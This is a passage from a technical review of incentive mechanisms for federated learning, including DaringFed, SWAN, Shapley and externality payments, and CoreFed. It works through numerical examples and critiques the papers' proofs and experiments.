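For example, let the bandwidth be 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and let the cost be $(1-\theta)^2(1.2-\mu)^2$, the function in Xin and colleagues' simulations, where $\mu$ is the bandwidth the client expects. A client with $\theta = 0.5$ accepts a reward of 0.09 only if $\mu$ is at least 0.6. With no signal, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the client refuses. If the server always reveals the bandwidth, the client joins half the time. The server can raise this to 80% by sending a "good" signal whenever the bandwidth is high and also 60% of the time when it is low. A client that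 gets this signal expects a bandwidth of exactly 0.6, so it joins.

The client in this example compares the reward with the cost at the average bandwidth, as DaringFed assumes, when it should compare the reward with its average cost. After a good signal, its average cost is 0.1275, so it loses money on average with a reward of 0.09. If the client used its average cost, the server would have to send the good signal less often, and the client would join about 66% of the time. Persuasion would still help, but DaringFed's rule for joining doesn't ensure individual rationality, even on average.

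The server also has to find a good reward without knowing how computing resources vary among clients. It divides the possible rewards and resource thresholds into small steps of size $\xi$ and records the share of past clients that joined at each threshold. It adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$ to this share, where $N$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number of times it has tried that threshold. This is a standard method for multi-armed bandits, where the bonus normally encourages a learner to retry options it has rarely tried. Here the bonus discourages this, because the server is minimising its payments and a higher estimate of how many clients will join makes a reward look more expensive.

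Xin and colleagues' objective is also a problem. They fix the model's target accuracy, treat its value as a constant and minimise payments, subject to a constraint that keeps out clients with few computing resources. No constraint requires any client to join, so a reward that every client refuses would be optimal.

They state two main results. If the server knows the distribution of computing resources, a unique equilibrium exists, and they give a formula for the signals. If it doesn't, the cost of the approximate solution is within $2\xi$ of the optimum. Both proofs have gaps:

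- The equilibrium proof requires the cost to be convex in computing resources and bandwidth jointly, but the stated assumption covers only each one separately. The simulated cost function meets the assumption but not the requirement. It is 0.1225 when both resources are 0.5, which is more than at either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9).
- The proof of the $2\xi$ bound assumes that no more clients join at the approximate reward than at the optimal one. The approximate reward is the higher of the two, so at least as many should join.

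There is also no limit on how much the server loses while it is still learning.

In the tests, one client arrived in each of 2,000 time slots. Xin and colleagues compared DaringFed with versions that lacked the signal, the changing price or both. The last three columns give the percentage points of accuracy that each reduced version lost:

| Data | Accuracy of full DaringFed | Loss without the signal | Loss with a fixed price | Loss without either feature |
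|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.38% | 0.82 | 1.45 | 5.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.11% | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| FEMNIST | 64.41% | 7.00 | 4.06 | 21.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.73% | 0.46 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

The full version of DaringFed was the most accurate on all four datasets, but outside FEMNIST the signal added less than one percentage point. The headline improvement of 16.99% matches the average relative gain over the version with neither feature. That gain was about 50% on FEMNIST and between 3% and 9% on the other three datasets. On artificial data, the server's utility improved by up to 12.6%. Xin and colleagues compared DaringFed only with reduced versions of itself, so the tests don't show how it would perform against a contract menu.

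### Allowing for error

A server may also have to rely on information that is honest but inaccurate. In *Robust Incentive Mechanism of Federated Learning for Data Quality Uncertainty*, Wang, Li and Yang (2024) start from a game much like Sarikaya and Ercetin's, in which the server pays for processor speed. A client with poorer data needs more local iterations. Each client estimates its data quality from limited evidence, and the server plans for the worst case within a set margin around that estimate.

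The best price is proportional to the square root of the worst-case number of iterations. If the margin allows for 44% more iterations than stated, the price rises by 20%, but the payment stays at its upper limit, so the client runs 17% slower. Planning for every client to be at its worst at once gives the most protection and the longest rounds. A milder version limits how many clients can be at their worst, which shortens the rounds but gives no guarantee if more clients than that fall short. In simulations with 100 clients on MNIST, more caution meant higher prices, slower processors and longer rounds.

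The method protects the server against errors within the margin, but it doesn't stop clients from lying. A client that claims to need twice as many iterations as it does gets a price 41% higher. If its total pay stays at the limit, it can earn the same amount while running 29% slower, which halves its energy cost and raises its profit by half.

### Learning the price

*Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) points out that earlier contract designs rely on prior knowledge of clients' private information. A menu of contracts requires the server to know at least the probability of each client type. Reinforcement learning is meant to remove this need. In *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* (2025), a design for industrial sensors and machines, the server sets each payment based on its past payments and the clients' past responses. The clients also learn, and they see one another's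 past choices, as in Zhan and colleagues' scheme.

In a simulation with two clients, Zhan and colleagues' networks settled close to the calculated equilibrium. If the server has the right types and probabilities, a contract menu comes with a proof that honest choices are best for clients and that no client loses by signing, but a learned price has no such proof. It may stop working if real clients behave differently from the simulated ones.

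Clients that return can also mislead a server that learns from their choices. In the two-type example, the low-cost client earns 0.44 from either contract, so it loses nothing by taking the smaller one. If enough low-cost clients do this, the server will overestimate the share of high-cost clients. If it estimates that only a quarter of clients have low costs, it will ask the high-cost type for 0.86 units instead of 0.67, and the low-cost client's profit will rise to 0.73.

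## A platform that lets clients train, buy or abstain: the SWAN mechanism

Some clients want the trained model but have too little data, or too high a training cost, to make training worthwhile. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Xiang Li, Bing Luo, Jianwei Huang and Yuan Luo, January 2026) proposes selling it to them. In its framework, model trading and sharing (MoTS), each client trains, buys the finished model or does neither. The SWAN mechanism (social welfare maximisation with application-aware and network effects) sets the payments and uses the buyers' money to pay the clients that train.

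### A leader that maximises welfare

A non-profit platform moves first, setting a price $p$ for the model and a reward $r_i$ for each client of type $i$ that trains. A client's type is the amount of data it holds, so a type-$i$ client has $D_i$ examples and a training cost of $C_i$. The clients then simultaneously choose whether to train, buy or abstain. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's generalisation error, which is its expected error on new examples, and let $U(\varepsilon)$ be the model's value to a client, which rises as the error falls.

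| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Abstain | $0$ |
| Train | $U(\varepsilon) - C_i + r_i$ |
| Buy | $U(\varepsilon) - p$ |

The reward can be negative, in which case the client pays to take part.

Earlier leaders looked after themselves. Sarikaya and Ercetin's server minimises its waiting time plus its payments, and the server of Luo and colleagues minimises its expected loss within a budget. Clients' costs matter to those servers only because they make work more expensive to buy. Li's platform maximises social welfare:

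$$W = \sum_i \left[K_i\,(U(\varepsilon) - C_i) + B_i\,U(\varepsilon)\right]$$

Here $K_i$ and $B_i$ are the numbers of type-$i$ clients that train and buy. The payments have cancelled out. Copying a model costs nothing, so in the best outcome every client gets it. The platform also has to keep the error below a limit, $\varepsilon_{\text{req}}$, which would be stricter for medicine than for film recommendations. Among the payments that meet these goals, it looks for those that use the least of its own money.

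### When another participant makes the model worse

A network effect occurs when one client joining changes the model's value to the others. Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game*, studied the case where more participants always help. In their main example, every client wants to estimate the average of the whole population. Clients look at the group's size, join if their gain covers their cost, and reconsider when the size changes. Suppose ten identical clients each find joining worthwhile only if at least five take part. A group of four shrinks to zero, while a group of five grows to ten. The server therefore needs to pay clients only until the group reaches this tipping point.

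Li and colleagues allow for newcomers that do harm. Their formula for the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d\gamma^2}{K^2}\sum_i \frac{K_i}{D_i} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

where $K$ is the total number of clients that train, $d$ is the number of features in the data, $\gamma^2$ measures the noise in each client's data, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the right model differs from client to client. The first term usually shrinks as more clients average out their noise. The second grows with every participant, from zero for a lone client towards $\sigma^2$, because a shared model fits each of them less well.

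With $d\gamma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the error changes as follows when clients with 5 examples join one that has 25:

| Clients that train | Noise term | Difference term | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 25 examples | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Plus one with 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Plus two with 5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| Plus three with 5 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Plus four with 5 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.14 |

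The first small client raises both terms. The noise term rises because the formula weights both clients' models equally, and the small client's model is much noisier. The second small client reduces the noise, but not by enough to offset the extra difference. From the third onwards, each additional one lowers the error slightly, though it never falls below 1 again. The small clients still gain from joining, since each would have an error of 2 on its own.

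As more clients of the same size join, the error approaches $\sigma^2$, whatever that size is. If each client has fewer than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ examples (10 in this case), the error approaches this limit from above, so newcomers eventually reduce it even if the first ones raised it. If each has more, the error approaches from below, so newcomers eventually raise it even if the first ones reduced it.

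A newcomer can make the model worse even when all the data come from the same distribution and $\sigma^2$ is zero. In that case, a newcomer who joins a single participant needs at least a third as much data as that participant to improve the model. As the group grows, this threshold rises towards half the harmonic mean of the participants' dataset sizes.

The formula gives every participant the same error, so some clients may lose much more than it predicts. Kabgere and SS (2026), in *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, trained models on citation networks and artificial graphs, and found that one client with an unusually structured graph lost more than half its achievable accuracy by joining. Such clients could split into separate groups, but SWAN trains one model for everybody.

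### How buyers pay for training

Suppose client A has 10 examples and a training cost of 0.8, and client B has 20 examples and a cost of 1.7. Their data come from the same distribution, $d\gamma^2$ is 10, and the model is worth $0.5/\varepsilon$ to each client. The last column gives each client's payoff under SWAN.

| Who trains | Error | Value to each client | Total cost | Welfare | Payoff to each client |
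|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.375 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Without payments, neither client would train. Neither would recover its cost by training alone, and if both trained, B would spend 1.7 on a model worth 1.33 and drop out. Welfare is highest when B trains and A gets a copy. SWAN achieves this by charging A 0.85 and paying it to B. A then gains 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, and B gains 1 − 1.7 + 0.85 = 0.15.

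A server that cared only about accuracy would want both A and B to train, although that lowers welfare. Accuracy and welfare conflict less as more clients share the benefit. If a third client wanted the model but couldn't train, welfare would be 1.5 with both A and B training and 1.3 with B alone. Li and colleagues prove general conditions under which maximising welfare also minimises the error.

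The payments follow the rule

$$p = U(\varepsilon) - \tau(\theta - L_0), \qquad r_i = C_i - U(\varepsilon) + \tau(\theta - L_0)$$

where $\theta$ is a score for the whole outcome, $L_0$ is the lowest possible score and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. Substituting the rule into the payoffs shows that training and buying both give a client exactly $\tau(\theta - L_0)$. Each client therefore does best by making whichever choice raises the score, and no client gains by abstaining. The game is a potential game with $\theta$ as its potential.

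The score $\theta$ is based on $L$, which is welfare plus a term that rewards outcomes within the error limit. Li and colleagues prove that if no type has more than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ examples, either all or none of the clients of each type train in the best outcome. In that case, the platform sets $\theta$ equal to $L$ at the all-or-none outcomes and interpolates between them. Each small client then raises the score by joining if the whole group would improve the model, even if the first few to join would make it worse. If some type has more data than the threshold, only clients above the threshold should train, and the platform uses $L$ itself as the score.

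Li and colleagues prove that SWAN reaches the best outcome and that, if its welfare is positive, the platform spends no money of its own. For example, if an application needed an error of at most 0.4, both A and B would have to train. A would pay 0.45 to take part, and B would receive that amount. But if their costs added up to 3 instead of 2.5, welfare would be −0.33 and the platform would have to contribute at least 0.33. This contribution is the extra incentive cost that the mechanism is designed to minimise.

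They also describe the clients' equilibrium as unique, but the example has two when there is no error limit. If A trains and B buys, each gets 0.10. If A then stopped training, there would be no model, and if B started, its payoff would fall to 0.08. Neither gains by switching, although welfare is 0.20 instead of 0.30. The payment rule alone does not move them to the better outcome, so the platform would also have to tell clients which outcome to expect.

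The result also depends on the assumption that the value of the model, $U$, satisfies $(\varepsilon - \sigma^2)\,U'' + 2U' \ge 0$, where $U'$ and $U''$ are its first and second derivatives. The example meets this condition. But when the error is below $\sigma^2$, the condition makes the model's value fall without limit as the error rises towards $\sigma^2$, unless the value doesn't depend on the error. Li and colleagues also assume that the value is never negative, so the two assumptions conflict when clients with plenty of data do the training.

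### Tests on 20 Raspberry Pis

The prototype had 20 Raspberry Pis connected over Wi-Fi to a desktop server. Ten held little data, five a medium amount and five a lot (50, 120 and 300 images on MNIST). Li and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained logistic regression on MNIST and convolutional networks on the other two, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

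To test the error formula, they started with the five largest MNIST clients and added small ones. The error first rose and then fell, as predicted. They report that both the measured and predicted errors peaked with four small clients. The formula actually peaks at three, but its values for three and four differ by less than 1%. The convolutional network on SVHN also followed the predicted trend, although the theory covers only linear models.

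They then compared SWAN with the method of Hu and colleagues and with a scheme that charges buyers the model's full value and pays fixed rewards. SWAN produced the highest welfare at every cost level on MNIST. As training became more expensive, the welfare from Hu's method fell quickly and the fixed rewards stopped attracting anyone. The fixed-reward scheme also worked only when the error limit was 1.332 or looser. SWAN's lead was larger on CIFAR-10, where the data were non-IID.

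The headline gains come from a different comparison, in which the rival is the best possible outcome of ordinary federated learning, where only clients that train get the model:

| Data | What varied | What stayed fixed | Gain in welfare | Cut in extra incentive cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | Cost per example | Error limit of 1.35 | 352.42% | 93.07% |
| MNIST, IID | Error limit | Cost of 0.01 per example | 100.48% | 79.38% |
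| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Cost per example | Error limit of 0.8 | 89.94% | 67.51% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | Error limit | Cost of 1.8 per example | 109.72% | 100% |

Much of the welfare gain comes from giving the model to clients that didn't train it. If 5 of the 20 clients train, giving the model to the other 15 quadruples its total value without any further training. The size of the gains also depends on the utility function the researchers chose, $U = 40/\varepsilon^{16}$, which makes a model worth about 17% more for every 1% cut in its error. This function meets their assumption about $U$ for IID data, but violates it for non-IID data whenever the error is below about $1.13\sigma^2$.

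### The model a buyer gets

The formula extends one that Liang, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived for linear regression in *Think Locally, Act Globally*. They average the clients' models with equal weights and measure the error on the data of the clients that trained. A client that trains alone therefore has no difference term, because its model fits its own data. A buyer's data may be quite different from the data used to train the model.

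If buyers differ from participants as much as participants differ from one another, a buyer's difference term is $\frac{K+1}{K}\sigma^2$ instead of $\frac{K-1}{K}\sigma^2$. In the example where a client with 25 examples is joined by up to four clients with 5 each, the buyer's error is 2.40 with the first client alone, then 2.10, 1.82, 1.65 and 1.54 as the others join. Every newcomer helps the buyer, including the two that make the model worse for participants. A client with 5 examples would do better to train alone, for an error of 2, than to buy the 25-example client's model, for an error of 2.40.

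This matters most when some clients have more than $d\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ examples. By Li's formula, the error is then lowest when the client with the most data trains alone, since adding anyone else raises both the error and the cost. SWAN would sell that client's model to everybody, and no federated learning would take place.

*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) shows a similar gap between participants and outsiders. It measured how well models ranked patients by risk, where a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model trained across 50 clinics averaged 0.635 at those clinics, compared with 0.542 for local models. At clinics that had not taken part, it scored only 0.554. A model trained on pooled data reached 0.654 at these outside clinics, so the low score was not simply due to their patients being harder to rank.

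The equal weights also exaggerate the harm that small clients do. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculated the errors under federated averaging's usual weights. When clients with 25 and 5 examples pool their models, the large client's error is 0.39 and the small one's is 1.72, whereas Li's formula gives 1.10 for both. The large client's error would be 0.40 alone, so it gains slightly from pooling. If the data are IID and clients are weighted by their number of examples, an extra client can only reduce the error, so the non-monotonic effect disappears.

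### Claimed data and differing needs

The platform pays each type's training cost, so it has to know how much data each client has. A client could gain a lot by overstating its data, as it could under a fixed reward. At a cost of 0.002 per example, an MNIST client with 50 images that claimed to have 300 would receive an extra 0.5, which is more than the roughly 0.41 that the model was worth to it at an error of 1.332.

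*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tries to catch false claims about how much data a client has by estimating the amount from the size of the client's updates. In its CIFAR-10 test, a client that tripled its claimed amount lowered the accuracy of federated averaging by 2.58%, and the correction removed nearly all of the loss. However, the estimate uses an adjustment factor that the client calculates itself, and the server can only check that the factor looks plausible.

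SWAN also assumes that the model is worth the same to every client, whereas Luo and colleagues gave each client its own intrinsic value. If A valued the model half as much as B did, A would refuse to pay 0.85 for a model worth 0.50 to it, and B would lose its only customer. Li and colleagues leave differing utilities to future work.

SWAN assigns no value to abstaining, but a real client that abstains may still have a decent model of its own. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compared the local model at each of three hospitals with models trained at the other two. The outside models were generally better when a hospital had few records, but local models generally caught up after several thousand examples, so a hospital with that much data has little reason to buy.

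Large clients may also object to how SWAN divides the gains, because everyone gets an equal share of the welfare at the best outcome. In the example, B does all the training but gets 0.15, the same as A. B could instead bypass the platform, sell its model to A for 0.95 and keep 0.25. A would still gain 0.05, so if B refused to use the platform, A would do best to accept. Externality payments, which charge or reward clients for their effect on others, would divide the gains differently.

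## Dividing the value of a single federation: core, Shapley and externality payments

SWAN gives every client the same payoff, whether it trained the model or only bought it. Cooperative game theory instead evaluates a division of value by what each group of clients could achieve without the others.

### Coalition value and the core

The value of a coalition $S$, written $v(S)$, is the most its members could gain in total by training together without anyone else. With transferable surplus, a division of the grand coalition's value is in the core if every group gets at least what it could make on its own:

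$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every } S, \qquad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N)$$

Here $x_i$ is client $i$'s share and $N$ is the set of all clients.

Suppose clients a and b each have a little data and client c has a lot. Alone, a and b are worth 1 each and c is worth 3. The pair ab is worth 2, the pairs ac and bc are worth 5 each, and all three together are worth 6.

Only one division is in the core. Since a and c can make 5 without b, they must get at least 5 of the 6, which leaves b at most 1. But b can make 1 alone, so it gets exactly 1. By the same reasoning a gets 1, which leaves 4 for c. When c trains with one small client, they make 1 more than they could separately, and the second small client adds only what it could make alone. The whole gain goes to c because c could train with b instead if a asked for a share.

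The core can also be empty. If the pair ab were worth 5 too, each of the three pairs would have to receive at least 5, for a total of at least 15. Each client belongs to two pairs, so the three clients' payoffs would have to sum to at least 7.5, but the federation is worth only 6.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value pays each client its average marginal contribution. Imagine the clients joining one at a time, and record how much each adds to the value when it arrives. Averaging over all possible orders gives

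$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. In the example, c adds 3 in the two orders where it comes first and 4 in the other four, so its value is 22/6, or 3.67. Client a adds 2 if it arrives second, straight after c, and 1 in every other order, which gives 7/6, or 1.17. Client b gets the same.

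| | a | b | c | a and c together | b and c together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value without the others | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley payments | 1.17 | 1.17 | 3.67 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| Core division | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Under the Shapley payments, a and c could leave together and share an extra 0.17, and so could b and c. The Shapley value is certain to be in the core if every client adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller coalition within it. Here a adds 2 when it joins c but only 1 when it joins b and c, and such diminishing returns are common with data.

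The argument for the Shapley value is fairness. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) explains that it is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the payments add up to the whole value, clients that contribute equally get equal pay, a client that adds nothing gets nothing, and a client's share for two tasks combined is the sum of its shares for each. The paper describes the exact calculation as intractable beyond about 20 clients. It needs the value of every possible coalition, more than a million with 20 clients, and each value may require training or testing another model. Sampling some of the orders in which clients could join reduces the work but still takes thousands of evaluations.

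### Free riding on a shared model

These divisions treat the clients' data as fixed, but clients also choose how much to contribute. A model that everyone receives is a shared good, so each client can free-ride on data that others collected.

Suppose four identical clients each value a model trained on $D$ units of data at $D/(1+D)$, and each unit costs its contributor 0.04. One more unit is worth $1/(1+D)^2$ to a client, which falls to 0.04 when $D = 4$, so a client training alone would collect 4 units. If the four share a model without payments, the total is still 4, because no client gains by adding a fifth unit. The clients save on costs, but the model is no better than the one each could have trained alone. The total that maximizes the four clients' combined value minus costs is 9 units.

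*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies clients that each want to reach an accuracy target on their own data while contributing as few examples as possible. In a stable equilibrium, every client reaches its target, and any client that cut its own contribution would miss it. In an envy-free equilibrium, any client that swapped contributions with one that gives less would miss its target.

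A stable equilibrium can require far more data than the optimum. Blum and colleagues prove that the price of stability, the ratio of the total data in the best equilibrium to the optimum, grows in the worst case at least in proportion to the square root of the number of clients, and that the best envy-free solution can be equally wasteful. The following linear example has the same structure as their proof. A large hospital works with 100 clinics, and every client needs useful data equivalent to 1 unit of its own. The hospital and each clinic find each other's data a tenth as useful as their own, and the clinics' data are useless to one another. The optimum is for the hospital to contribute 10 units and the clinics nothing. But the hospital needs only 1 unit, so it would never give more than that, and each clinic would have to supply at least 0.9. Those contributions would be worth at least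 9 to the hospital, which would then give nothing. In the only stable equilibrium, the clinics contribute 1 unit each, for a total of 100, so the price of stability is 10.

When payoffs are linear, targets are equal and usefulness is symmetric, the clients that contribute at the best stable equilibrium supply the least total data that meets their own targets. Any waste comes from the other clients giving nothing, even if their data would be the most efficient for the group. If every client contributes, the equilibrium is optimal.

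*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proves a stronger result for clients that want a model with error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In its example, the price of stability is $(\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\log(1/\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2.5 for a target error of 1% and 4.1 for 0.01%, and it grows without limit as the target error shrinks.

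Blum and colleagues tested federated averaging on handwritten characters from EMNIST with four clients, two of which had harder images. Each had 1,600 training images and wanted 70% accuracy, starting from a small network already trained to 55%. In all 100 runs, every client reached its target by the tenth pass over the data. A client that used only a quarter of its images still had a 94% chance of doing so, although no client training alone reached 70% with half its data or less. An alternative method, MW-FED, uses more data from clients that are still below their targets and less from the rest. It cut that client's chance to 45%, which leaves less room for free riding.

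### When an equilibrium exists

A stable equilibrium may not exist. In another example by Blum and colleagues, client A's single data point solves the learning problems of A and B, B's solves those of B and C, and C's solves those of C and A. If A and B contribute, B can stop because A's data point is enough for it. C then has to contribute, which lets A stop, and the cycle continues without end.

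The hard accuracy target causes the cycle. *Incentives in Federated Learning* (Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) instead lets each client maximise its payoff minus its cost, and proves that an equilibrium exists whenever each payoff is continuous and concave in the client's own data and the cost is increasing and convex. In the cyclic example, suppose a client with an unsolved problem guesses between two answers, so that solving it adds 0.5 to the client's accuracy, and a data point costs 0.1. If every client contributes with probability 80%, there is a 20% chance that a client's neighbour leaves its problem unsolved. The client's own data point is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on average, which equals its cost, so no client gains by changing its probability of contributing.

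Maleki and colleagues' 2026 method uses the same kind of utility, and clients reach the equilibrium while the model trains. In each round, the server sends out the model and everyone's current dataset sizes. Each client calculates whether a little more data would raise its utility, then increases or decreases its dataset size by one step accordingly.

The main tests by Maleki and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use Blum's linear payoff, under which each extra example a client uses brings it the same gain, however much the others contribute. Each client should therefore use either all its data or none. Their clients settled on intermediate amounts because of a small penalty added to guarantee a single equilibrium. Without the penalty, three of five clients on MNIST used all their data and two used none, for a total of 46,000 examples. Maleki and colleagues present this as a method for choosing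 the best of several equilibria, but the game has only one unless some client's cost exactly equals its gain. The function they minimise to make the choice also rises with total participation, so it would favour the equilibrium with the least data. Clients in these tests ignore the benefit of their data to others, but none cuts back because others contribute more.

### Two payment rules

Payments can make clients take account of one another. Murhekar and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme that compares each client's cost with the average cost of the others. It pays a client part of any excess and taxes any shortfall at the same rate, so the payments add up to zero. In the example with four identical clients, a rate of three quarters reduces the effective cost of a unit from 0.04 to 0.01, and the clients then collect the optimal total of 9 units. Murhekar and colleagues prove that, with linear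 costs, an equilibrium in which everyone contributes maximises welfare among all outcomes in which everyone contributes.

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, compare two further rules. In their model, client $i$ contributes $s_i$ examples at a cost of $\gamma_i$ each. The useful data available to it are $D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the usefulness of client $j$'s data to client $i$ and $w_{ii} = 1$. The model is worth

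$$a_i = 1 - (1 + D_i)^{-\beta}$$

to client $i$, where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the value grows. The four-client example is the case where $\beta$ and every $w_{ij}$ equal 1. The client's utility is $a_i - \gamma_i s_i + p_i$, where $p_i$ is its payment.

The Shapley rule comes from Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*:

$$p_i = \varphi_i - a_i$$

A client receives the difference if its data add more value than the client gains from the model, and pays the difference if they add less. Here the value of a coalition is the total payoff to all clients when only the coalition's members supply data. This total includes payoffs to clients outside the coalition and excludes costs, so it is not what the coalition could earn by leaving the federation.

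The externality rule is

$$p_i = \gamma_i s_i - \frac{\beta D_i}{(1+D_i)^{\beta+1}}$$

It refunds the client's cost, then charges for all the useful data available to the client, at a price per unit equal to what the last unit is worth to it. Under both rules, the payments add up to zero. The four-client example gives these results:

| Arrangement | Total data | Value of the model to each client | Total cost | Social welfare |
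|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone trains alone | 16 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| Shared model, no payments | 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.04 |
| Shared model, Shapley payments | 20.6 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 2.99 |
| Shared model, externality payments | 9 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 3.24 |

Shapley payments stop the clients from free riding, but the clients then collect more than twice the optimal amount of data, and welfare is slightly lower than with no payments at all. The Shapley value averages a client's contribution over coalitions of every size, including small ones where extra data are worth the most. A client therefore earns more from another unit of data than that unit is worth to the actual federation. A server that cares only about accuracy might still prefer this rule.

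Under the externality rule, identical clients that contribute equally pay each other nothing. The incentive comes from how the payments would change if one client changed its contribution. At the optimum, one more unit is worth 0.01 to each of the four clients, so a client that contributes it receives 0.01 from each of the other three. These payments plus its own benefit equal the unit's cost of 0.04.

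Alkarmi and colleagues prove the following results, mostly for equilibria in which no client contributes nothing or everything it has:

| Property | Shapley payments | Externality payments |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | Never reached | Always reached |
| Individual rationality, identical clients | Holds | Holds |
| Individual rationality, differing clients | Can fail | Holds if nobody's data harm others |
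| Reciprocity | Always 1 | 1 if identical clients contribute equally; can be lower otherwise |

Individual rationality here means that each client does at least as well by taking part as by training alone. It applies only to single clients, so a group might still gain by leaving together. Reciprocity is the lowest ratio of total benefit ($a_i + p_i$) to Shapley value across clients. It cannot exceed 1 when payments add up to zero, because giving one client more than its Shapley value leaves less for another.

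### When clients' data differ

Shapley payments can overcharge a client whose data help few others. Suppose a client's data help nobody else, and the model is worth 0.8 to it when trained on its own data, 0.7 on the others' data and 0.9 on both. If we treat the others as one client, its Shapley value is the average of 0.8 and 0.2 (0.9 − 0.7), which is 0.5. It therefore pays 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5) for data that improved its model by only 0.1, and it would do better to leave.

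Under the externality rule, a client's utility depends only on the amount of useful data available to it, and rises with that amount. If no client's data are harmful, the optimum gives every client at least as much useful data as it would collect alone, so no client loses by joining. But a client that supplies very useful data gets little of the gain. In one calculation with three clients, the third client's data were three times as useful to the second as the second's own. The second client got 1.39 times its Shapley value, and the third got 0.80 times its own.

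One client's data can also harm the others, for example when hospitals follow different clinical protocols. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, under the externality rule, a client whose data do net harm to the others is worse off than it would be alone, so it has reason to leave. A client's Shapley payment also depends on how the others' data affect it. In a test with four clients, one client received compensation for slight harm from the others' data, and it still gained by staying when its own data did mild harm.

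They also trained networks on MNIST with three clients, each holding 400 images spread evenly over the ten digits. When the cost per example was low, the two rules gave similar accuracy and welfare. At ten times that cost, Shapley payments gave slightly higher accuracy but lower welfare, and some clients would have done better alone. The theorem rules this out for identical clients, so either measured accuracy did not follow the assumed formula or the clients had not reached an equilibrium.

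The externality rule is harder to run. Each client has to propose a contribution and a price for every client, and each client's data must benefit at least three clients, including itself. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated the optimum directly and left for future work an algorithm that clients could use to reach it.

### Core stability without money

Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, apply the idea of the core to the model itself. Clients receive no payments, and client $i$'s utility is $u_i(\theta) = M - \ell_i(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the shared model, $\ell_i$ is its loss on the client's data, and $M$ is a constant above the largest possible loss. A group $S$ of the $n$ clients blocks $\theta$ if some other model $\theta'$ satisfies

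$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(\theta') \ge u_i(\theta)$$

for every member, with at least one strict inequality. A model that no group blocks is core-stable.

The factor $|S|/n$ makes this condition much weaker than the ordinary core for small groups, although the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it only slightly weaker. With three clients, a pair can block only if each member's utility rises by at least half, and a single client can block only if its utility triples. A core-stable model may therefore leave a client with little more than a third of the utility it could get alone, so core stability does not guarantee individual rationality.

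CoreFed maximises the product of the clients' utilities. In each round, the server weights client $i$'s update by $1/u_i$, so clients that the model serves badly count for more. If the losses are convex, as in linear and logistic regression, the resulting model $\theta^*$ satisfies $\sum_i u_i(\theta')/u_i(\theta^*) \le n$ for every other model $\theta'$. No group $S$ can then block $\theta^*$, because blocking would require a ratio of at least $n/|S|$ for every member and more for at least one, which would push the sum above $n$. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only models close to the trained one, and it rules out only blocks with larger gains.

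The result depends on the choice of $M$. Suppose another model would cut the loss of two clients out of three from 1 to 0.1. With $M = 1.5$, their utilities would rise from 0.5 to 1.4, so they would block. With $M = 3$, their utilities would rise by only 45%, from 2 to 2.9, so they would not block. The server also has to trust the losses that clients report. With $M = 3$, a client that reports a loss of 2 instead of 1 doubles its weight.

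In a CIFAR-10 test with three clients and the 2014 network VGG-11, CoreFed raised the worst-served client's utility from 0.25 under federated averaging to 1.63 and lowered the other two clients' by 2% to 4%. The worst-served client could have blocked the averaged model by itself, because its utility more than tripled. In another test, the researchers added noise to two clients' images. CoreFed raised the utility of the client with the noisiest data from 1.42 to 1.95 and lowered the others' by less than 1%. The researchers had argued for core stability partly as protection for clients with good data against those with bad data, but this small shift favored the client with the noisiest data. They checked stability only by comparing CoreFed's model with the one from federated averaging, so a group of clients might still prefer some third model.

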